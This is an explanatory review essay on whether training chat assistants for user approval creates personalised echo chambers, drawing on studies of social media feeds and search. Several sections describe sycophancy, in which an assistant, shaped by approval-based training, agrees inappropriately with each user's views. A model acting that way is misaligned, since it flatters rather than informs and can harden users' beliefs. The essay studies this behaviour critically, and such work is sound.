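# Does optimising chat assistants for user approval produce personalised echo chambers?

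## What a personalised echo chamber is and how an assistant could create one

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models. Their makers train them partly on human approval. People compare answers, and training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind they prefer. People often like to hear that they are right, so researchers have worried since at least 2022 that an assistant will give each user a version of their own opinions and make them more confident in those opinions.

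In a city about to vote on a rent cap, a tenant and a landlord might each ask an assistant, in the same words, whether the cap would be good for the city. Before asking, the tenant says that landlords have squeezed her neighbours for years, and the landlord says that rent caps ruin housing. The assistant might give both the same answer, with the arguments on each side. It might give both the same assessment but different practical advice, since tenants and landlords face different paperwork. Or it might tell the tenant that the cap would protect families and the landlord that it would choke off building. In that last case, the assistant has worked as a personalised echo chamber if each of them is then more certain than before.

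### Selective exposure, echo chambers and filter bubbles

The oldest idea behind this worry is selective exposure, people's tendency to choose information that fits what they already believe. It comes partly from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that contrary ideas cause discomfort and so make people more selective about what they take in. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* presents this alongside an early objection from the psychologists Freedman and Sears that people's jobs, schooling and friends may expose them to information they agree with, even if they don't look for it. Dahlgren (2021) argues in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure* that people have a moderately strong motive to seek information that supports their views but only a weak motive to avoid information that challenges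 them.

An echo chamber is a setting in which a person mostly meets views like their own and grows surer or more extreme in them. The term goes back to a 2001 book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His article *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) describes websites that let customers assemble "a personal newscast". Sunstein feared that people would end up hearing "echoes of their own voices". In this account, the customers do the filtering themselves. The harm comes through group polarisation, in which like-minded people who discuss a question tend to finish with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Sunstein explains this partly by the arguments people hear, since a like-minded group supplies many for its own side and few against. Members also shift their positions so that the others will think well of them. An assistant could limit the opposing arguments a person hears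 just as well as a group could, although it offers no peers to impress.

Eli Pariser introduced the idea of the filter bubble in a 2011 book. His opening anecdote, quoted in Bruns's *Filter bubble* (2019), is about two friends who searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One got news of the spill and the other got investment information. In an interview with The Marginalian, *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser defined the bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters build for each user, mostly out of sight. The term now usually means a narrowed range of information that an algorithm selects for a person based on their past behaviour. Pariser also expected a "you loop", in which a click brings more of the same content, which prompts the next click and narrows the range further.

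People confuse these terms partly because their inventors defined them loosely. Bruns complains that neither Sunstein nor Pariser ever gave a clear definition, so researchers have had to supply their own for each empirical study. The meanings have also drifted. By 2017, in *A prison of our own design*, Sunstein was describing how companies such as Facebook sorted people into like-minded groups, which is close to Pariser's complaint. Some scholars merge the terms on purpose. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "echo chamber" for both across the 129 studies they review. They also conclude that whether a study finds an echo chamber depends largely on how it measures one.

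*Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review from the Reuters Institute, offers the most useful way to separate these concepts. It uses "echo chamber" for an outcome, whatever the cause. A filter bubble is an echo chamber produced mainly by ranking algorithms, without any active choice by the user. Selective exposure is then a competing or contributing cause. An echo chamber must also both magnify a message and insulate it from rebuttal, according to the review, so data from a single platform can never establish that somebody lives in one. The landlord may get nothing but agreement from his assistant and still read a newspaper that supports the cap. A study of an assistant can only test whether the conversations lean towards the user and whether they cause belief reinforcement, meaning an increase in the extremity or certainty of a view the person already held.

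### How an assistant differs from a feed

Most of the evidence on filter bubbles concerns social media feeds, whose recommenders rank existing posts and videos, whereas an assistant writes its own text. The recommender estimates how likely a particular user is to engage with each item and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, engagement is the main objective of almost every social media recommender, though platforms measure it differently. YouTube predicts watch time, while Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. The design is still in use. X released code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes a system that ranks posts by predicted engagement, using a model architecture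 taken from the language model Grok-1. X did not publish the weightings, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out, so outsiders cannot tell why a given post ranks where it does.

An assistant writes its answer on the spot, so it can argue for the landlord's exact opinion, however unusual, and echo his phrasing. A feed can show him an article against rent caps only if somebody has written one. A feed also mixes many authors, including some he may not want to read, whereas the assistant replies in a single voice. And because the conversation is private, strangers can't respond to what the assistant tells him and researchers can't collect it, as they could with a public post.

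An assistant is closer to a search engine than to a feed in that it mostly responds to what the user typed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, whereas a search term constrains the results fairly tightly. Some of the one-sidedness in an assistant's answers may therefore start with the user, which makes blame harder to assign than it is with a feed.

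The training signals also differ. Engagement is behaviour, and people engage with many things they dislike, whereas approval is a judgement. Yet approval may be no better than engagement as a target for avoiding echo chambers. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* raises the possibility that ranking a feed by what users say they want would reduce angry content but reinforce echo chambers.

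### Approval, sycophancy and personalisation

The standard way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two or more replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these choices to give higher scores to the replies people tend to pick, then trains the assistant to write replies that score well. The score estimates approval, and people can approve of a reply that isn't true or useful.

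Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced the term into research on language models in 2022 as a bias that results from RLHF. Fear of echo chambers was part of the motivation from the start, according to *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have since measured several different behaviours under that name. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with factual errors, endorsement of what a user did in a personal quarrel, support for a user's political views, and failure to question how a user frames a request for advice. An assistant that scores high on one of these may not score high on another, so its agreement with a user's wrong arithmetic is weak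 evidence of how it handles the rent cap.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studies the narrower problem of "inappropriate agreement", in which an assistant endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification. The paper distinguishes this from agreement that is warranted because the user has made a valid claim or stated a genuine preference.

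Personalisation is any change in an assistant's answers that comes from what it knows or infers about the user, whether in tone, examples, level of detail or conclusion. It need not involve sycophancy, as when an assistant gives a landlord the form meant for landlords. An assistant that praises every question is sycophantic without personalising its answers. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) notes that much sycophancy is barely personalised, consisting of stock praise with a little context added, though companionship systems can tailor it far more closely. In a personalised echo chamber, the assistant agrees with the user when it should not, and its agreement depends on who the user is. Batzner and colleagues warn that a common test, in which researchers describe an invented user and check whether the answer changes, can mistake ordinary personalisation for sycophancy.

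### The four links

For training on approval to produce personalised echo chambers, four things must all be true.

1. Optimising an assistant for approval raises its agreement with users.
2. This agreement makes answers differ between users according to their views.
3. Answers that lean towards a user's view strengthen that view.
4. The strengthening lasts, or builds with use.

Any step in this chain can fail. People might reward accuracy more than agreement, or reward agreement mainly where the user is right. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) identifies training on human feedback as the likely origin of sycophancy, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues find only a weak preference for validating answers in the data that such training uses. An assistant might flatter the tenant and the landlord about their insight but give them the same analysis of the cap. Or the two of them might read slanted answers without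 being swayed.

Whether slanted answers strengthen beliefs is disputed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) concludes that they raise users' confidence without bringing them closer to the truth, while *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents its evidence as a reason to worry less. Even if a single conversation had a clear effect, we would not know how long it lasted. A user might feel surer of a view for an afternoon and forget the conversation before an election, or might return every evening and move a little further towards that view each time.

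The debate about feeds gives a reason to examine each link separately. Dahlgren argues that talk of filter bubbles conflates a strong but trivial claim about technology, that personalisation gives people different information, with a speculative claim about society, that it polarises them. People then treat evidence for the trivial claim as evidence for the speculative one. Researchers studying assistants would make the same mistake if they showed only that answers differ between users and concluded that users' beliefs had hardened.

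A company can train one model that gives different people different answers, because "agree with whoever is speaking" is a single policy whose output depends on its input. Take an invented population in which half the users favour the rent cap, half oppose it, and everybody approves only of answers that match their own view. An assistant that always takes the same side earns approval half the time, while one that takes each speaker's side earns it every time. Training on the users' pooled judgements therefore favours giving the two groups opposite answers, even though the developer never asked for this. Real people are less single-minded, so the effect will be weaker, but training will still push the assistant towards agreeing with each user, even when users disagree with one another.

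The policy needs only a cue to the user's view. Pariser's bubble required a history of clicks, but an assistant can pick up the landlord's view from one sentence in the current chat, or from a saved memory or profile if the product has one. Without a cue, the same assistant may give a balanced answer, and a tester who asks only neutral questions will not find the problem.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

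A researcher might collect real conversations and find that a tenant's conversations lean towards a rent cap and a landlord's lean against it. A personalised echo chamber would produce this pattern, but so could other causes.

The users may have asked leading questions. "How do rent caps protect families?" and "Why do rent caps ruin housing?" invite different answers, and an assistant that takes each at face value will supply them to anyone who types those words. The slant then enters through the question, as a form of selective exposure. To exclude this, a test has to hold the wording fixed and vary only what the assistant has learned about the user. (An assistant that never questions a loaded premise may still have a fault, and some researchers count that as sycophancy, but it is not a response to who is asking.)

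Or the assistant may have the same slant in all its answers. If it favours rent caps whoever is asking, the tenant will agree with it, and a study of tenants alone would find agreement and perhaps stronger beliefs too. The landlord would get the same answer and dislike it. Such a slant may matter a great deal politically, but it pushes everyone in one direction, whereas a personalised echo chamber pushes people apart. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by comparing users on both sides.

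Agreement may also be warranted. If the tenant correctly says that the draft law exempts new buildings, the assistant should confirm it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore label each claim before judging the reply, with separate labels for contested claims and for claims that rest on faith or values. Political questions involve many claims of these kinds, and researchers have no list of correct answers to check them against. The assistant can properly tell the tenant and the landlord that the cap would help or hurt the people each cares most about. But if it tells each of them that the evidence settles the question in their favour, it has agreed inappropriately with at least one of them, and a researcher can establish that without knowing which.

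## What studies of social media feeds found

Most direct tests of the filter bubble come from social media feeds and video recommendations. Researchers can change what an algorithm shows a random group of users, then compare their opinions some weeks later with those of users whose feeds were left alone. The results seem to conflict. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 changed people's feeds substantially but barely changed their measured opinions, whereas an experiment on X in 2023 shifted opinions on several political questions within seven weeks. However, the teams made different changes and measured different outcomes.

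### The Meta experiments of 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook's owner Meta and outside academics ran experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. The academics registered their analysis plan before they had the data, and Meta could not block publication of the results.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, switched a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the ranking algorithm to a newest-first feed for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Surveys found no significant change in political knowledge, in polarisation on the issues, or in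 affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that the chronological feed also didn't affect whether people signed petitions or went to rallies.

A chronological feed is an imprecise test of the filter bubble because it changes so much at once. In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that the extra untrustworthy content may have increased polarisation while the more mixed sources reduced it, leaving no net change. They also say that hate speech increased, which seems to be a mistake, since Guess and colleagues report that slurs and incivility fell on Facebook. The rest of their objection holds, so finding no effect from switching off the whole algorithm doesn't show that ideological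 filtering has none.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) first measured how much content people saw from like-minded sources. The study used a Facebook classifier to estimate each user's political leaning and scored Pages and groups by their audiences. The median American user got 50.4% of their content from sources on their own side and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from their own side. Political posts and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

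The team then recruited 23,377 users and, for a random half of them, ranked all content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower in the feed from late September to late December. Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Political opponents accounted for less than half of the difference, with a share of 27.9% compared with 20.7% in the control group. The share from sources in neither camp was 35.9%, compared with 25.6%.

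The study found no detectable change in any of its eight main measures of attitude, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity, views of the candidates and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero (the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), and the team could rule out an effect larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any measure. Users also partly offset the change, because they were more likely than the control group to click on, like or comment on a like-minded post when they saw one.

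Nyhan and colleagues offer several reasons for the null results. Political posts are a small part of Facebook, and Facebook is a small part of most people's information. Few people change their minds during a bitter election. For ethical reasons, the team reduced like-minded content, whereas the worry about filter bubbles is that algorithms increase it. The participants had also already used Facebook for years. The experiment therefore shows that reducing like-minded content in an established bubble for three months does little to change adults' opinions, but not whether the bubble helped to form those opinions.

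In a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that these users saw far less political news and clicked on less partisan news, but their political attitudes did not change.

### Adding slant on an imitation of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the opposite change, from balanced recommendations towards slanted ones. They built a website that looked and worked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

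In the first three experiments, participants answered policy questions roughly a week before they used the site, and the team sorted them into liberal, moderate and conservative thirds. Each person then watched an opening video and chose the next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. The team took the recommendations from YouTube's own network, which it had cut down into two versions. Three of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side. Everybody then answered the policy questions again, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

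The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. In the gun-control experiment and the first minimum-wage experiment, the slant had no significant effect on policy views. In the second minimum-wage experiment, it shifted conservatives 0.03 to the right on the scale, and moderates who had begun with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The shift among conservatives is a small instance of belief reinforcement, but liberals showed no similar shift, and it didn't appear in the other two experiments.

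Insensitive surveys don't explain these null results. The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and their surveys did detect an effect of the opening video. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video ended slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. The fourth experiment gave participants no choice of videos and compared sequences that grew steadily more extreme with ones that stayed equally extreme throughout. The growing extremity made no difference, though moderates again moved towards the side they had watched.

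The comparison was mild, however. Even people in the slanted group could choose an opposing video each time, and the recommendations depended on the last video rather than on anything the site had learned about the viewer. The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment (Liu and colleagues put the median in comparable studies at 101 seconds) but short compared with watching every evening. The paper leaves open whether months of exposure would have an effect, or whether a small group of people might be unusually susceptible.

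### How counterfactual bots separate the algorithm from the viewer

Liu and colleagues chose the slant of the recommendations themselves. To measure how far YouTube's own recommendations lean, researchers run sock-puppet audits, in which artificial accounts watch videos and record what YouTube recommends next. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 of these accounts, sixty in each of six political groups from far left to far right, and logged the recommendations after every video.

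An audit of this kind shows what YouTube recommends to an account with a given history, but it cannot show how much the algorithm adds, because that depends on what the person would have watched anyway. If 60% of a far-right viewer's recommendations are far-right videos, but the viewer would pick such videos 80% of the time anyway, then the recommendations contain a smaller share of far-right videos than the viewer's own choices.

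Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) devised a way to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

1. The researchers take a real person's viewing history from a panel of 87,988 Americans and cut out a run of 120 videos.
2. Four bots, each with its own Google account and an empty history, watch the first 60 of these videos in the same order. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
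3. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the other 60 videos that the real person watched.
4. The other three bots stop copying the person and follow a rule. One always plays the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
5. The researchers score every video for partisanship, according to its channel, and subtract the score of each rule-following bot from the score of the control.

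The paper defines preference as experience minus algorithm. For example, using made-up scores, if the control bot's videos average 0.15 to the right and the sidebar bot's average 0.05, the viewer's own choices account for the remaining 0.10. A negative result would mean the recommendations were more partisan than the viewer.

The team ran this on 125 histories, 93 of them from viewers of far-right news. The researchers deliberately picked more of these histories because they made up only about 1% of the full sample. Under all three rules, bots that followed the recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was larger for people with heavier far-right viewing. A further run with far-left viewers gave a similar result.

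A second experiment measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has lost interest in them. Bots copied a far-right viewer's history for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 videos of the switch, their sidebar recommendations were much the same as a centrist's, regardless of how long the far-right history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 steps later. This is weak support for Pariser's "you loop", since the recommendations mostly followed the viewer's latest choices in either direction.

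The control is flawed because the bot copies the choices of real viewers who had used YouTube with its recommendations switched on. The formula therefore counts some of the algorithm's past influence as the viewers' own preference. Liu and colleagues mention another audit, with 100,000 bots, in which researchers concluded that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. The two findings are compatible, because recommendations can be milder than a far-right viewer's own choices and still be well to the right of what a centrist gets. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that their results apply only to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and that their bots compressed months of viewing into a few days.

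Bots have no opinions to change, so audits that use them can only measure exposure. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) studied both bots and people in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. They trained 8,600 bots on real viewing histories to learn how to shift recommendations, then gave a browser extension to 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month. For some users, the extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab for two weeks, so that the videos entered their watch history. YouTube then recommended more news to them, and they watched more of it, from a wider political range. The effect on range was strongest among conservatives. A banner about the benefits of following the news, shown to other users, had no observable effect.

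Yu and colleagues also found that recommendations affected later viewing more than viewing affected later recommendations. This is hard to reconcile with Hosseinmardi and colleagues' conclusion that viewing mostly reflects what people already want. People seem willing to watch a good deal of news that they wouldn't have looked for. But the extra news had no effect on polarisation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or their political participation.

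### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments could only take an algorithm away from people who already had it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also gave an algorithmic feed to people who had been using a chronological one. X let users choose between the two feeds in 2023, so the researchers needed no help from the company. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person used, randomly assigned everyone to one of the two, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

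About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those whom the researchers switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed on the chronological one. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations.

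The other three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, and switching them to the chronological one changed none of these views. A small sample can't explain this, because the group was about three times as large as the one that started on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by people they did not follow, and it favoured political activists over news organisations, whose posts appeared 58% less often than in the chronological feed. Some users who moved to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. The team found that the chronological feed would have shown these users 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it showed users who had never switched. Someone who leaves the algorithm after years of use still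 follows the accounts they found through it, so much of the content stays the same. This would also help explain why the chronological feeds in the Meta experiments had no political effect, while studies that took people off Facebook altogether did find some effects.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed over X's default react differently to political content from people who had not. The result held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other characteristics, but they accept that unmeasured personality differences could still play a part.

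### A common shift is different from a bubble

In the X experiment, the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents, whereas a filter bubble would have shown Democrats fewer of them. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%.

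The tenant starts at −4 and the landlord at +4 on a scale from −10 (strongly for the rent cap) to +10 (strongly against it). If a feed pushes both one point against the cap, they end at −3 and +5. Their average has moved by one point, but they are still eight points apart. If a personalised feed instead pushes each one point further in their own direction, they end at −5 and +5. Their average is still zero, but they are now ten points apart.

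The studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues' policy questions run from liberal to conservative, so they can detect a push to the right. Nyhan and colleagues mostly measured how extreme people were and how closely they kept to their own party's line, which would detect people moving apart. A survey that reports only the average position will miss people moving apart into bubbles, and one that reports only average extremity will miss a shift that everyone shares, so one platform could produce both results.

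The two patterns can occur together. When Gauthier and colleagues split their sample by party, Republicans and independents accounted for the change in opinion, while Democrats hardly changed their views, though the sample was too small to be sure. If the result is right, a push in one direction mainly affected people who already leaned that way, which widens the gap between the parties even without personalisation. The feed was also partly personalised, since the algorithm promoted posts by activists of the user's own party more strongly than those of the other party's activists.

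Other platforms have had their own common slants. The audit with 360 bots found that YouTube leaned left. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that bots received more Republican than Democratic material. Its researchers built models to check whether video or channel popularity could explain the difference.

### Filtering by ideology and filtering by tone

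Ludwig and colleagues came closer than the other teams to testing the filter bubble as Pariser described it. They collected 10,801 news articles about migration from American sites and 5,157 from German ones. In each country, they asked a sample of people to rate some of the articles and state their politics. They used the ratings to train a recommender that predicts which articles readers with a given political orientation and level of political interest will like. New participants, 1,306 in the United States and 1,786 in Germany, then received articles that suited their politics, a balanced selection or a random one.

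In both countries, the recommender that favoured articles in line with readers' politics made moderates more polarised on the issue than random articles did. It had no such effect on people with more extreme views, who may have had little room to become more polarised, and it did not increase affective polarisation (hostility towards other parties) in either group. In Germany, the balanced selection reduced affective polarisation among moderates but increased it among people with more extreme views.

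This is the best evidence among these studies that personalised slant can reinforce beliefs, and it differs from the mostly null results on the imitation YouTube. Ludwig and colleagues compared slanted articles with random ones, chose the slanted ones to fit the reader, and kept to a single heated topic. Any of these might explain the difference. The effect appeared in only one part of the sample, on a site the researchers had built. The study therefore shows that filtering by ideology can polarise people, but not how often it does so on a real platform.

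The other interventions that changed attitudes dealt with hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under another title), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and marked the post as hostile if it had at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down for some users and adding more of them for others.

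Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-run trend in American politics. Both estimates are imprecise, and the range of uncertainty around each nearly includes zero.

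*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people and for up to six months. It compared five alternative ways of ranking posts with the platforms' own. When pooled, the five reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees in the difference between people's ratings of the two parties. Two of the five had a significant effect by themselves. One ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower, and the other added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. The estimates for the two designed to show people surprising or widely acceptable political posts also showed reductions, but these were not significant.

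The Meta experiment on like-minded sources was large enough to detect an effect of that size on affective polarisation, so its null result is probably due to what the team changed. Nyhan and colleagues changed which side the posts came from, regardless of content, while Piccardi and colleagues changed the tone of posts about the other side. Hostility between parties seems to respond more to the tone of a feed than to its political balance.

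Stray and colleagues also found that people reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, mainly because of the added news and the posts that contradicted political stereotypes. But added news was one of the two changes that clearly reduced polarisation. A company that optimised its feed for user approval might have dropped it.

### What the studies allow us to conclude

The experiments support Dahlgren's warning that a difference in what people see should not be treated as a difference in what they think. The Meta team cut like-minded content by a third, and both YouTube experiments changed what people chose to watch, yet opinions barely changed in all three. A small change in exposure also doesn't rule out an effect on opinions. On X, the algorithm raised the probability that a post was conservative by only 2.9 percentage points, but opinions still shifted, perhaps because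 users also changed whom they followed.

Short studies can miss slow effects, even when they are very precise. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* notes that about six weeks of altered ranking on Facebook changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, while the nationwide growth people want to explain is 1.1 standard deviations. An effect of only 0.014 every six weeks would add up to 1.1 in ten years if none of it faded. No experiment of this length could rule that out, although the essay gives other reasons to doubt that social media contributed so much. In heise online's *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*, the researcher Philipp Lorenz-Spreen likewise says of the X study that judging long-term effects would take much larger field experiments.

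There is little evidence on whether such effects build up over time. In an earlier experiment with a news recommender, Ludwig and others found that people became more hostile to other parties the longer they used a version that favoured negative articles, though people who kept using it may have differed from those who stopped. The effect Stray and colleagues found after several months was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. The interventions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of steady growth.

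Removing a system can also have a different effect from introducing it, but this depends on whether the system causes changes that outlast it. Piccardi and colleagues found changes of about equal size when they added hostile posts and when they removed them. A week of angry posts may affect only people's mood, whereas X's algorithm left users following more conservative accounts. An experiment that takes a feed or an assistant away from people who have used it for years measures only the effects that end when it is removed. To measure the rest, researchers need people who haven't started using it yet.

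## How search engines and AI search return what the question implies

A person can get one-sided answers from a system that has no information about them. Someone who suspects that coffee is unhealthy may search for "caffeine health risks" and get pages about risks, because the search engine is built to return relevant pages. Someone who thinks coffee is healthy may search for "caffeine health benefits" and get pages about benefits. Both find more support for what they already believed, even though the engine treats them identically and either would get the other's results by typing the other's query.

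A one-sided question can get a one-sided answer without a user profile or training on approval, so this is the main rival explanation for slanted conversations with chat assistants. How much it explains depends on how often people ask one-sided questions and how much the answers influence them.

### How beliefs direct searches

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the narrow search effect, people's beliefs influence the words they search for, and search tools designed for relevance return results as narrow as those words. People then revise their beliefs less than they would have after seeing broader results.

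People's search terms tend to lean towards what they already believe, but only weakly. Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people to write a search term they would use to learn more about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term. Most terms were neutral, and the share that leaned to one side ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The correlation between a person's belief and the direction of their term ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, depending on the topic. In a second study, 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The correlation was 0.34, which means beliefs accounted for only about 12% of the variation in direction. Few people seem to do this on purpose, since only 8% of the second group said they had written their search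 term to confirm what they believed.

In six studies with 1,658 participants, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposing phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase. The difference ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. On a seven-point scale, people who searched for caffeine's benefits rated it 5.06 on average, compared with 4.43 for those who searched for both benefits and risks and 3.51 for those who searched for risks. When 251 other people were given the same caffeine phrases but all saw the same balanced results, their beliefs did not differ, so the phrases alone did not cause the difference.

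ChatGPT's answers had a similar effect. Another 774 people read an answer to one of the phrases from ChatGPT, running the now outdated GPT-3.5. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, yet readers' beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which phrase ChatGPT had answered. Searches can also affect what people do. In a laboratory study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

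Assigning people opposite search phrases exaggerates what happens in ordinary use, where most search terms are neutral. Leung and Urminsky tested the whole sequence by asking 751 people for their beliefs about caffeine and having them all write a search term. Some then searched with their own term, and the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own terms, those who began one point more positive about caffeine ended 0.64 points more positive, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the broad term. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the direction of people's search terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64.

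Both figures are below one, so people who began far apart tended to end closer together, even after searching in their own words. Random variation in survey answers would produce some of this convergence. Narrow searching slowed the convergence, which is a weaker effect than reinforcing beliefs.

### Broadening the results

People do not easily correct for narrow searches. In a study of 130 people, asking some to run a second search did not weaken the link between their beliefs before and after searching. In another study, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Thinking beforehand about how the opposite search might have changed their views reduced the gap between the two groups from 1.67 points to 0.87.

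Leung and Urminsky then changed the algorithm by building a search engine that could secretly replace the results for a person's own search term with a broader set. They tested it with 770 participants on the question of how thinking abilities change with age. Participants who saw the broader results ended with an average belief of 3.88, compared with 3.28 for those who saw results for their own terms, where a higher number means a more positive view of ageing. A version that alternated the two kinds of result had a similar effect on beliefs about caffeine. They also built two chatbots on ChatGPT and tested them with 793 people. They instructed one to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover pros, cons and several perspectives in the same number of words. Users of the broader chatbot ended with a more positive view of ageing, at 3.98 compared with 3.40.

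Participants rated the broader results as just as useful and relevant as the narrow ones. This is encouraging for assistant designers because it suggests that people do not always rate balanced results lower. Stray and colleagues found a small drawback to adding news to people's feeds, but people researching a question may welcome information they would scroll past in a feed.

However, these broadening studies compared averages, so they do not show whether people who began on opposite sides ended closer together. Only the caffeine study with 751 people tested this, and it found a small effect. Leung and Urminsky also chose topics on which people were open to persuasion, and they expect broader results to have less effect on politically polarised topics.

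### When the wording matters less

A search tool can weaken the narrow search effect by rewriting the query. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. Bing did not do this consistently, and they still found the effect when they repeated the caffeine experiment on it.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, found less sign of this in the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They wrote questions about pregnancy and baby care, such as whether infants can have juice, in three versions: one neutral, one asking whether something is safe, and one asking whether it is unsafe. For 118 questions, all three versions produced a summary. The researchers read these summaries and found no significant association between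 the slant of the question and the slant of the answer.

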